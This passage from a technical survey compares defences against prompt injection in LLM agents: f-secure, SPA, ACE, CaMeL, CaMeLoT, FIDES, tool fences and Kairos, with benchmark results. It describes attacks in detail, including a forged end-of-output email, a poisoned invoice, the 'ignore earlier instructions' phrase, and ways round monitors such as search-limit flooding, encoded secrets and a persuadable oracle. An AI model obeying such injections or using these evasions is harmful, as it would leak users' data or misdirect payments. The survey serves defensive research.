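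On InjecAgent, no attacker's app ran in any of the 1,054 cases. The best combination of models, GPT-4o for the abstract stage and o3-mini for the concrete one, completed 75.2% of the user's tasks. Most failures happened in matching. ACE found the right app in 82.1% of cases, and 91.7% of those then ran without error. With one model for both stages, ACE completed between 47.2% and 67.8% of tasks. InjecAgent hides its injections in tool outputs, so the security result is not evidence that ACE resists malicious descriptions. Li and colleagues tested one such attack of their own, but their argument that the abstract planner never sees a description is better evidence.

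The two-stage approach did much worse when *SPA* offered it as an option and tested it on AgentDojo. About 75% of runs ended because an invented tool had no match. With label checks off and no attack under way, the agent completed 14.1% of tasks, compared with 53.0% when the planner read the real tool descriptions. A single missing match can make the whole plan fail, which hurts tasks that need several tools. The tests used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and a stronger one might match tools better. The attack tested did not alter tool descriptions, so the results show how much abstract planning reduces task completion but not how well it protects against malicious descriptions. For a fixed set of tools, it seems better to review the descriptions once and then lock them. Abstract planning makes more sense where users install apps that nobody has vetted.

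### Labels that outlast a request

ACE handles one request at a time. *SPA* uses an invoice to illustrate a further problem that arises when an agent remembers earlier results. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. If the agent stored the invoice without its label, the planner may treat the instruction as part of its own memory, and the payment may go to the attacker's account.

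*SPA* stores every result in three separate parts: the value, its label and a description. The description is for later planners, and no planner ever sees the value. It gives the format of the data, the purpose of the step, the meaning of the result and the request that produced it. The planner writes the purpose and meaning before any tool runs, so nothing in the invoice can influence them. On Tuesday, the new planner reads the description of the Acme invoice and includes a step to retrieve the result. The executor then fetches the value along with Monday's label.

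The planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then traces the labels through the plan, including its branches and loops. If the plan fails this check, *SPA* abandons the request instead of asking for a revised plan, because a planner that received the checker's objections could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. This means a simple formatting mistake by the planner also ends the request.

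To test this, *SPA* adapts all 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, with the attacker's content in place from the start. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks and 95.4% without, so planners can usually recognise a stored result from its description alone. The figures fall to 73.4% and 80.1% if cases where the earlier request stored nothing count as failures.

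The security results are harder to interpret. With label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs, but the scoring may be at fault, because the successes include two runs in which *SPA* had already rejected the plan. As a control, *SPA* showed the stored values to later planners with label checks off. Attack success rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, and task completion rose from 62.5% to 65.9%. Hiding the values therefore made little difference to security in this test, but the paper concedes that the test was weak, because AgentDojo's injections were not written to lie dormant until a later request. The case for hiding stored values still depends on the reasoning about Monday's invoice.

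### Stalled agents and compromised colleagues

Strict labels can stop an agent from doing its job. In *SPA*'s tests on single requests with no attack, label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required more trusted data. The labels may have been correct, since the data did come from outside and many of the tasks required acting on it.

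In return, the checks had little measurable security benefit on the benchmark. They reduced the number of successful attacks from four of 949, all on the same banking task, to none. (*SPA* also reports in one passage that the checks cut attack success by 25 to 35 percentage points on three of the four task suites. That can't be right if the overall rate without them was only 0.4%, and the passage may be describing task completion.) Planning before reading had probably stopped most of the other attacks, but *SPA* doesn't include an ordinary agent for comparison to confirm this. The benchmark also tests mainly injected instructions, whereas checks on a tool's inputs are most useful against false data, such as a changed account number. It therefore gives a good measure of the 24-point loss but not of the checks' benefit.

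Stalling is likely to get worse the longer an agent keeps its results. A join never improves a label, so every summary or merged file is at best as trusted as its least trusted source, and untrusted results accumulate, a problem known as label creep. Marking whole categories of sources as trusted reduces stalling, but untrusted content from those sources can then reach the agent's plans.

If an attacker takes over a coworker's email account, Wu and colleagues' configuration labels the attacker's message T, and the monitor passes it to the planner, which may follow its instructions. Neither Wu and colleagues nor *SPA* tests this case, but it follows from the rules. Execution-trace non-compromise doesn't rule it out, because that property only compares situations with identical trusted data. An honest coworker who forwards a stranger's email could have the same effect. The join rule would label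 the forwarded message correctly, since that message combines two people's words, but only if the email tool can separate the quoted part from the rest.

Using more than two labels would limit the damage. A builder could rank the user above colleagues and colleagues above strangers, and require different levels for different actions. *SPA* supports this by giving each tool a minimum integrity level for its inputs and for the decisions that led to the call. The agent could then be allowed to notify the manager on the basis of a colleague's email, but not to make a payment. An attacker who hijacked the colleague's account could still cause a false notification.

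Every extra level adds more to configure, and mistakes are easy to miss. In *SPA*, nothing checks that the configured labels are right. ACE requires users to label every source of information, including their own requests, and cannot detect a leak from a source they mislabelled. It is safer to treat unlabelled data as both untrusted and private. The agent will stall more often, but the user will notice a stalled request, whereas a wrongly trusted source may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

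## Checking each step between planner and executor

In f-secure (short for "flow-secure"), a system that Wu and colleagues published in September 2024, the monitor acts on the labels before every step. It decides which earlier results the planner may read, checks the form of the step the planner then writes, and keeps the step's output in its own memory.

### The format of a step

The planner in f-secure writes each step as a structured record with five fields:

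- *Index* is the number of the step.
- *Instruction* describes the step in ordinary language.
- *Object* names the one tool or language model that will carry it out.
- *Data_input* gives the tool's parameters, or the material for the model.
- *Data_output* describes the result the planner expects.

The numbered references to earlier results go in *Data_input*, where {Data_output: 2} means the output of step 2. In the file-merging task, step 2 of the plan reads *integrated.txt* and step 3 sends {Data_output: 2} to the doctor.

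The format also makes steps easy for ordinary code to check. The monitor can look up the *Object* field in a list of tools, whereas judging a free-text plan would probably require another model.

### The six stages

Wu and colleagues divide the handling of a request into six stages:

1. Load the labels. When the user logs in, the monitor loads that user's label settings.
2. Plan. The planner receives the request inside a fixed prompt template, along with the steps so far and any earlier results the monitor lets through. It writes one new step.
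3. Check the syntax. The monitor checks the name, type and value of each field, including whether the parameters and references have the right form. If the step fails, the planner writes it again.
4. Execute. The monitor fetches the data the step lists, whether trusted or not. The executor runs the named tool or model, which can use nothing else. Each output gets a label by the join rule.
5. Record. If the step succeeded, the monitor stores the output in temporary memory and puts a reference to it in the *Data_output* field. It then adds the step to the trace. If the step failed, the planner writes a new one.
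6. Return the results. The planner ends the task by writing a step marked as an end signal. The monitor gives the user the results and moves the stored outputs, with their labels, to main memory.

Stages 2 to 5 repeat until the planner sends the end signal. The user can set a maximum number of steps to keep the loop from running forever.

The security check happens in stage 2. Before the planner writes a step, the monitor reduces each earlier output o, such as a list of emails, to its trusted items:

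o|ι = {x ∈ o : I(x) ⊑ ι}

If any items remain, the planner sees them in place of the reference. If none remain, it sees only the reference.

The prompt template instructs the planner to use loaded data where it exists and to write a reference only where it doesn't. If a user asked for a summary of all three budget emails and one was withheld, the planner might summarise the two it could see and omit the third without warning. A builder could avoid this by giving each withheld item its own reference.

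The syntax check does much less for security. It tests whether the executor can run a step but doesn't test whether the step is sensible. A planner that has read only trusted text may still write to the wrong manager by mistake, and the monitor will allow it. Asking the planner to rewrite a badly formed step is safe, because the step came from trusted data alone. Retrying after a failed execution is riskier, because untrusted data may have caused the failure.

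### The budget task, step by step

Wu and colleagues recorded a full run of the budget task with GPT-4 Turbo and Gmail tools. The trace has three steps:

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instruction* | Search the first three emails in the inbox for budget details | Notify the manager that a budget exceeds $1,000 | End signal |
| *Object* | Gmail search | Gmail send | None |
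| *Data_input* | The inbox, with a limit of three messages | The manager's address, a subject line and a message about the $1,024 budget | None |
| *Data_output* | A list of three emails | A confirmation that the email went out | End of the task |

The planner writes step 1 from the request alone, because there are no earlier outputs. The monitor labels the coworkers' emails about the research budget ($724) and the marketing budget ($1,024) as trusted (T) and the attacker's email as untrusted (U).

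The attacker's email disguises its order to send the figures elsewhere as a new task. Before the order, it imitates the end of the search result and then a confirmation that the agent has finished its work. This can fool a model that reads the search result as one long text, but the monitor labels each email separately, so the forged ending doesn't affect the label.

For step 2, the loading rule admits only the two emails marked T, and the planner writes the notification itself. The planner used only trusted content, so the notification is trusted too. The email tool returns a confirmation labelled T, and the planner ends the task.

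In the file-merging task, the third step passes the merged file to the email tool by reference, and the monitor fetches the contents despite their U label. The doctor therefore receives the patient notes with the attacker's instruction underneath. In the deletion task, Alice likewise receives the injected instruction along with the report. Neither email changes the trace, so the guarantee holds in both cases. But if Alice has an agent that reads her mail without a monitor, it may obey the instruction. *SPA* identifies the underlying limitation that f-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call.

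### Why untrusted data cannot change a step

The proof that f-secure satisfies execution-trace non-compromise starts with two information sets, Q₁ and Q₂, that agree on all trusted data. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so it is enough to show that, after the same earlier steps, the next step is equally likely under Q₁ and Q₂.

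The proof first shows that every step is trusted. Write p for the prompt, which consists of the template and the user's request. The label of step i is the join of the labels of everything the planner read:

I(sᵢ) = I(p) ⊔ I(s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ⊔ I(loaded outputs)

The template belongs to the planner and the request comes from the user, so I(p) ⊑ ι. The planner reads nothing else for the first step, so I(s₁) = I(p) ⊑ ι. Suppose all steps before step i are trusted. The loading rule admits only outputs labeled at or below ι, so every term in the join is at or below ι. The join is therefore also at or below ι, which makes step i trusted. By induction, every step in the trace is trusted, so the planner may always read the full list of its earlier steps.

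The planner reads only trusted data, so its input is the same under Q₁ and Q₂. Since the model is also the same, it gives the same probabilities for the next step.

Execution could still undermine this, since tools and models handle untrusted data between planning stages. The proof shows that they cannot rewrite the trace, because only the monitor can call the function that records a step, and that the join rule prevents them from marking untrusted data as trusted. After execution, Q₁ and Q₂ still agree on everything trusted, so the same argument applies to the next step.

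The proof does not depend on how the model works. It still holds if a builder replaces the planner with a newer model, as long as the new model also receives its input only through the monitor.

The written proof is imprecise in places. It includes the claim that the traces under Q₁ and Q₂ are equal, which can't be literally true of a planner that samples its steps at random. The fix, used above, is to compare the probabilities of the next step after identical earlier steps.

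Tools that select what to return create a more serious gap. In the recorded run, the search returned at most three messages, newest first, and the attacker's email was the oldest. If the attacker sends two more emails, the search returns those two and the research budget of $724, and leaves out the marketing email. The monitor withholds the attacker's emails, so the planner receives no budget over $1,000 and the manager gets no notification.

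The trace changes even though the trusted emails in the mailbox are the same, which the definition forbids. The proof assumes that information sets with the same trusted data produce the same trusted outputs. That is true of a tool that reads a named file, but not of a search with a limit. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability and might count this as one, although the search tool is working as designed. A builder can prevent this by searching emails from trusted senders separately, so that strangers' emails don't count towards the limit.

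### The attack tests

Wu and colleagues ran their attack tests on *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. The other 32 steal data and succeed only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker.

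Each case begins just after the agent has fetched the hostile content, and the benchmark scores what the agent does next. The base setting uses the attacker's instruction alone, while the enhanced setting adds a fixed phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

The f-secure tests used tool outputs from the dataset. They also offered the model two tools besides the user's and the attacker's, because a model with only two to choose from might pick the attacker's without any prompting. The attack success rates were:

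| Model | Ordinary agent, base | Ordinary agent, enhanced | f-secure, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 67.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.7% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.9% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |

All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for the ordinary agent are only of historical interest. They also depend heavily on how the developer sets up the agent. Zhan and colleagues measured 23.6% and 47.0% for a GPT-4 agent that ran on a ReAct prompt, but only 6.6% and 7.1% for a GPT-4 fine-tuned to call tools. The "enhanced" attack did worse than the basic one against Gemini and Claude, perhaps because those models had learned to recognise its wording. An attacker who adapted the wording to each model might have done better against the ordinary agents.

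Every tool output was labelled untrusted, so the planner never received an injection, and the zeros follow almost directly from that. They are useful evidence that the code withholds what it should, but even a useless system that showed the planner no tool outputs would have scored the same. The tests also left out attackers who know the design and target the labels or the tools.

### Accuracy and speed

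To measure usefulness, Wu and colleagues ran three exercises from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In the single-tool exercise, the agent types a string by calling one tool for each character. The multiple-tool exercise has a separate tool for each of the 26 letters. In the relational-data exercise, the agent answers questions by combining information from three database tables. These are the shares of tasks with a correct final result, with the ordinary agent's figure before f-secure's:

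| Model | Single tool | Multiple tools | Relational data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% → 75% | 80% → 60% | 71.4% → 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 90.5% → 95.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% → 90% | 9.5% → 95% | 61.9% → 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |

Accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The paper credits the step format, which seems a plausible explanation for Gemini's jump from 9.5% to 95%. The smaller differences mean little. The relational-data scores fit a set of 21 questions, which would mean that GPT-4 Turbo gained only one question and Claude lost only one. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 96.5% of individual steps right in the multiple-tool exercise but completed only 60% of the tasks, because one missed step can make a task fail.

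The monitor adds negligible delay. Checking a step took 0.27 to 0.58 milliseconds and recording it took at most 0.16 milliseconds, while the model took 1.1 to 2.7 seconds to write the step. The paper reports the monitor's time as 0.0001 of the writing time, but its measurements give a ratio of up to about 0.00065.

However, these are times per step, and hiding data from the planner can add steps. An ordinary agent can summarise an email as soon as the text is in its prompt, but f-secure's planner has to send an untrusted email to a separate model. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, measured this effect in PFI, a system that also replaces untrusted results with references. On AgentDojo, the average time per task rose from 5.45 to 8.91 seconds, and average token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes) rose from about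 5,700 to 10,900. Most of the increase came from the extra model calls. f-secure's real overhead is probably closer to these figures than to a fraction of a millisecond.

### What withholding data costs

The main weakness in the evidence for f-secure is that the attack tests use the label "untrusted" while the accuracy exercises use "trusted". The exercises therefore only compare two ways of prompting an agent, and don't show how many tasks fail when the planner can't read strangers' text. They also contain no such text, since typing letters and querying a fixed database involve no outsiders.

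Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this, because they tested usefulness and security under one label policy. The policy trusted company email addresses, private files and certain websites, and treated most other outside content as untrusted. They approximated f-secure by switching off two features of PFI, and did not run the original f-secure code. One feature lets the planner read untrusted text if the user approves. The other warns the user when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive tool call or the final answer.

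The main score is the share of tasks the agent completes without any attack succeeding. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, ten of them altered for this test to involve more untrusted data, the f-secure version scored 40.21%. The ordinary agent completed 81.44% of the tasks but scored 12.37%, because attacks succeeded on most of those it completed. On 19 operating-system tasks based on a benchmark called AgentBench, the f-secure version scored 10.53%, or two tasks. The ordinary agent completed 89.47% but scored zero, because attacks succeeded on every task.

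The gap between 81.44% and 40.21% can't be attributed to the loading rule alone, because the score also counts a task as failed if false data gets through, such as a phishing link in a summary, and f-secure's guarantees don't cover that. The operating-system result is even harder to generalise from. Kim and colleagues wrote 14 of the 19 tasks themselves and chose only tasks that read file names or contents, which are especially hard for a planner that can't read untrusted files.

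PFI's results give a cleaner estimate of how many tasks f-secure loses. With GPT-4o, PFI completed 61.86% of the AgentDojo tasks, about 20 percentage points less than the ordinary agent. No attack counted as successful, but an attack counted as stopped whenever PFI warned the user, who might have approved the action anyway. f-secure probably loses at least as many tasks, since its planner can't request untrusted text at all. The 24-point loss reported in *SPA* is a poor estimate for f-secure because it came from checks on tool arguments, which f-secure doesn't have.

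Some of this loss may disappear as models improve. Kim and colleagues examined 108 cases in which the ordinary agent succeeded and PFI failed. In 54.63% of them the planner used a reference incorrectly, and in another 21.30% it wrote a poor query for the model that reads untrusted text. These were 2024 models working with an unfamiliar format, so better prompts or training could reduce such mistakes.

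A stronger model will not help if the next step depends on untrusted text. When a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, the planner needs to know what the guide contains, but f-secure withholds that text even though the user wants the agent to act on it. How much this matters depends on the agent's tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper that introduced FIDES, classifies tasks by which planners can complete them, and a builder could do the same with a sample of real requests before choosing this design.

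A builder can also easily measure how much the loading rule reduces performance by running the same tasks with an ordinary agent, with f-secure and every output labelled trusted, and with f-secure and realistic labels. Any difference between the two f-secure runs comes from withholding data. The difference between the ordinary agent and the all-trusted run shows the effect of the step format.

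## Choosing what to block: planner inputs, plans or actions

f-secure acts on the planner's input, by withholding untrusted text before the planner writes each step. A monitor can also act elsewhere. It can hold the agent to a plan written before anyone read an email, or it can let the planner read hostile text and refuse the harmful actions that follow.

Keeping all untrusted text from the planner protects the plan itself, so an attacker can influence only the data that passes through it. If the monitor checks only actions, an injection may take over the plan and make the agent waste effort, skip a step or give the user a false answer, since the monitor stops only the calls that its policy forbids. In the budget task, the plan could include a message to the attacker only if untrusted text had reached the planner, and the monitor would then have to catch that message.

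### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) writes the whole plan before any tool runs, as do ACE and SPA. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls.

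For the budget task, the program might do the following:

1. Search the mailbox for the latest three emails about budgets.
2. Have the quarantined model return the budget in each email as a number.
3. If any number is above 1,000, email the manager.

The attacker's email reaches only the quarantined model. That model may follow the email's instructions, but the program accepts only a number from it, so the attacker can at most supply a false one. For example, a claimed budget of $5,000 would send the manager a false alarm. The email can't add a step that sends the attacker a message, because the interpreter runs only what is in the program.

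The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Each tool has a policy, a Python function that checks the tags on a proposed call and allows or denies it. A policy for the email tool could require that the recipient's address come from the user and that the manager be allowed to read the figures. The fixed program provides control-flow integrity, and the policies protect the arguments they cover.

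CaMeL doesn't satisfy execution-trace non-compromise, because the emails determine whether step 3 sends anything. But it can handle the budget task even if all three emails come from strangers, whereas f-secure's planner would receive none of the figures.

CaMeL is a poor fit for tasks whose steps nobody can write in advance, so *Kairos* leaves it out of tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, *Kairos* reports that attacks on CaMeL succeeded 0.2% of the time, but that CaMeL completed only 38.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent. Nobody was available to approve blocked calls in that test. In its developers' own tests, CaMeL used about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent.

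### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. If the privileged model wrote a budget program that takes the manager's address from an email signature, CaMeL would search the mailbox and run several extractions before refusing to send the message. CaMeLoT, an extension that appeared in September 2026, finds the fault before the first tool runs.

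It translates the program into a finite-state machine, whose states are points in the program and whose transitions are possible next steps. Values from the quarantined model count as tainted, as does anything computed from them. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and loops, and assumes that any branch may run and any loop may repeat any number of times. A model checker, which is software that examines every reachable state, then tests the machine against rules such as this one:

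AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path". The faulty program breaks the rule, so the model checker returns the path that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT turns this path into a repair prompt, and the privileged model tries again, up to a set limit. SPA rules out such retries. Retries are risky in CaMeLoT wherever its rules are incomplete, because a repaired plan only has to satisfy the existing rules.

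The rules can also require that something happen. A security team might demand that any agent that opens an incident ticket eventually resolve or escalate it. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express such a requirement.

Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in full. The other six depend at least partly on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. They ran both systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. On 22 tasks, both systems let through a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. Of the other 75, the systems agreed on 59 about whether to block the plan.

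CaMeLoT allowed nine plans that CaMeL blocked, mostly because of CaMeL's run-time restrictions on readers. It also blocked seven that CaMeL completed. Six of those were office tasks, where the trustworthiness of most tool outputs depends on run-time facts, so CaMeLoT has to treat those outputs as untrustworthy. Repair was almost entirely switched off, and some of the blocked tasks might have passed on a second attempt. By the same counts, CaMeL blocked 26 of the 97 harmless tasks.

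These runs contained no injections, so they measure coverage and overhead but not protection. In another experiment, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans by hand, one for each of seven rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had deliberately chosen rules beyond CaMeL's reach, so the result is weak evidence of how often such plans occur in practice.

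### Hiding values from the planner

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work step by step. It keeps one label for everything in the planner's context and compares each item in a tool result with that label. If adding an item would make the context less trusted or more confidential, FIDES can store that item in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. If coworkers are marked as trusted, the budget task runs much as it does in f-secure, and the planner sees a variable name in place of the attacker's email.

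The difference appears when the planner needs something hidden. It can send a question about the variable to a quarantined model, or it can inspect the variable itself. Inspection puts the text into the planner's context, which then stays untrusted. FIDES therefore permits a tainted plan and relies on a policy engine to check labels before tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives two basic policies:

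- A consequential call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who will receive the data may read it.

A builder can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting untrusted message text.

Suppose again that all three budget emails come from strangers. If the planner inspects them, it finds the $1,024 budget but can no longer send the notification. It can instead have the quarantined model check whether any budget exceeds $1,000, restrict the answer to yes or no, and inspect only that answer. FIDES can record the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept one untrusted bit while refusing untrusted text. An attacker could still flip the answer but couldn't fit an instruction into it. The paper's experiments used a version of FIDES without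 these restricted answers, so they don't show how well the restriction works.

#### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee is a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Take the steps of one run and let g be their combined effect on stored data. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ when two starting states agree on all public data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

A step that copies a secret into a public file breaks this rule, because the public file would differ between the two states. But the rule applies the same steps to both states, so it doesn't cover what an observer learns from the choice of steps. If the budgets are secret, someone who sees the agent email the manager can infer that one of them exceeded $1,000. Noninterference would forbid this leak, which explicit secrecy allows.

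Explicit secrecy concerns leaks. The first policy protects against injected actions, but only for calls that the builder classes as consequential.

#### Clean plans and checked actions compared

The FIDES experiments on AgentDojo used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared several planners with and without policy checks. The attack counts below exclude cases that the researchers believed the benchmark had scored wrongly. The completion rates are simple averages over the four task suites, measured without attacks.

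| Planner | Can it read untrusted text? | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | No | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | 0 | 41.9% |
| Variables only | No | No | 0 | 46.5% |
| FIDES | On request | No | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On request | Yes | 0 | 50.0% |

The setup in the second row lets untrusted content influence the plan but checks the resulting actions, while the one in the third row keeps that content out of the plan and does no checks. Both stopped every attack and reduced the number of completed tasks by a similar amount. FIDES without checks let 21 attacks through because its planner could open any variable. The two results with no successful attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers labelled every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. A real builder has to label sources without knowing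 where an attack will come from.

By the paper's classification, 26 of the 97 tasks can be done without any model reading tool results, and another 51 need only a quarantined model to read them. FIDES could in principle complete all 77. In the remaining 20, the next step depends on the data, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The agent has to read the file, and the policy then blocks any payment or account change in those instructions.

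GPT-4o also failed tasks it could have completed because it confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the context's trust. OpenAI's o1, another 2024 model, raised completion in the travel suite from 41% to 68%. The paper's summary gives the loss from hiding data, with policy checks off, as 6.3%. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 percentage points, so the smaller figure probably refers to o1.

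Hiding data can also make an agent act on partial evidence. In one banking task, the user asked for a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see amounts and dates, but FIDES had hidden the descriptions. The planner treated one large transaction as suspicious without opening its description and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

#### The release in Agent Framework

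In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature in version 1.3.0 of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and publish it in a comment. The file reader labels its output private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user for approval. By default, the framework also hides untrusted results from the main model.

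If a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats it as trusted and public, although treating it as untrusted would be safer. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether to make the default stricter.

The announcement is also inconsistent about comments. Its introduction describes refusing comments whenever untrusted content is in scope, but the sample code declares only a public-data limit for the comment tool. A developer who wants the stricter rule should declare it for that tool and test it.

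### Withdrawing tools

A fence leaves the text visible and takes tools away. In Dongol's model, the plan is fixed but the model carrying it out reads untrusted content and may insert calls of its own. The monitor keeps a set C of tools that the agent may use, and allows a call only if its tool is in C. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a fixed set R:

C ← C \ R

If R includes every tool that an injection can call and the monitor never restores access to those tools, the fence theorem applies and the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to follow. Afterwards, the monitor silently denies each injected call, and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits during those calls and otherwise takes the same steps, so each run of the real agent matches a run of the reference agent with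 the same messages.

The theorem has several further assumptions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected program could instead overwrite a variable that the plan later sends.
- The times at which the model obeys follow a fixed schedule, which doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals.
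- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The definition also doesn't count a difference in the number of messages as a leak by itself.
- The run ends. For an agent that loops forever, the theorem also needs the model to stop obeying injections at some point.

The theorem covers only leaks, but its proof matches all the calls the monitor allows. A fence that withdraws a deletion tool should therefore stop an injected deletion under the same assumptions.

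#### Why the fence must come first

Dongol compares three plans that each ask the monitor to withdraw the send tool, a request called a lock. They differ only in when they ask:

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injected message could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Anything already in memory |
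| Early Fence | Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

Middle Fence applies the lock after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret. If the agent still remembers private data from an earlier session, an injection in the email can make it send that data before the lock is in place. Early Fence has no such gap, and neither does an automatic fence if the monitor withdraws the tools before it releases the untrusted text to the model.

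The same placement makes the budget task impossible. The agent has to read the emails before it knows whether to write to the manager, and by then it has lost the email tool. Relative security doesn't detect this failure, because the reference agent loses the tool too.

Dongol doesn't measure how many tasks agents fail because of fences, but the FIDES experiments give a rough idea. An ordinary planner with policy checks behaves much like an agent with a fence, since it loses its consequential tools once it has read untrusted text. The checks cut task completion from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack suite and from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking. Completion didn't fall for travel tasks, because the policy let many travel tools run after an untrusted read as long as they didn't send out private data. Fences suit agents that only summarise what they read, or that finish their risky work before reading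 untrusted text.

#### Keeping a tool under tighter limits

An agent that must send email after reading needs a narrower restriction. One option is to ask the user to approve the email, but the approval has to cover the exact message. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the monitor allows the next email, whatever it contains. An injected call sends her private data first and uses up the approval, so her own reply never goes out. If Alice approves the exact arguments, the injected call succeeds only when it would send the same reply. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched her reply.

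A builder can also write the limits in advance. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for permissions that the agent uses up. For the budget task, a policy could allow one message, addressed only to the manager's entry in a trusted directory. The monitor would refuse the email to the attacker even if the agent proposed it. The monitor counts an attempt as soon as it authorises the call, so an email that failed to send would use up the only permission. An injected message to the manager could also use it up.

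Long-running agents also need their tools back for the next request. Restoring them while an untrusted email from an earlier request is still in the context reopens the leak. Dongol's session fence restores tools only when a new model session starts and carries over nothing from earlier untrusted content.

### Holding actions at the system boundary

The designs above need control of the planner or the tool interface. A company that uses a closed coding agent may have neither. Kairos, from October 2026, runs the unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that leave it. It can also postpone a decision until the agent's later behaviour provides more evidence.

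The policy first refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. Kairos releases any other effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. Otherwise it defers the decision. It writes a deferred file change to a staging copy that only the agent sees, and holds a deferred message at the boundary while the agent receives a placeholder reply. Kairos can't postpone requests whose answers the agent needs, such as loading a web page, so it decides those immediately.

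A second language model, called the oracle, then compares the deferred effects with the user's task and decides whether to release or discard them. A human can fill this role instead.

In the budget task, the agent reads all three emails and may follow the attacker's instructions. Kairos holds the message to the attacker because the address came from an untrusted email. The oracle should find that nothing in the request justifies the message and discard it. Kairos then notifies the agent that the message was not sent and that the rest of the task still applies. The notification to the manager can go out directly if the user supplied the address and the policy allows the manager to see budget data.

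*Kairos* uses the example of a setup guide to show why waiting is useful. The guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves code changes. Legitimate guides do this too, so Kairos stages the script. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the transfer and the oracle discards the script.

Kairos guarantees confinement, meaning that every outside effect passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before release, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. This holds even for a fully hostile agent, provided that the virtual machine is secure and has no unmonitored channel. Kairos does not guarantee that it releases the right effects. It recognises values by matching text, ignoring capitalisation and spaces, so an agent that encoded a password before sending it could escape the check. The oracle also reads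 untrusted text, so an attacker may persuade it to release an effect that the policy deferred, although the oracle cannot overrule a refusal.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. With no attack, it completed 85.1% of tasks, about the same as the undefended agent. When the researchers removed the oracle and refused every deferred effect, task completion fell to 42.7% and attack success barely changed. Nearly all of Kairos's advantage over strict designs therefore comes from letting a model decide the doubtful cases.

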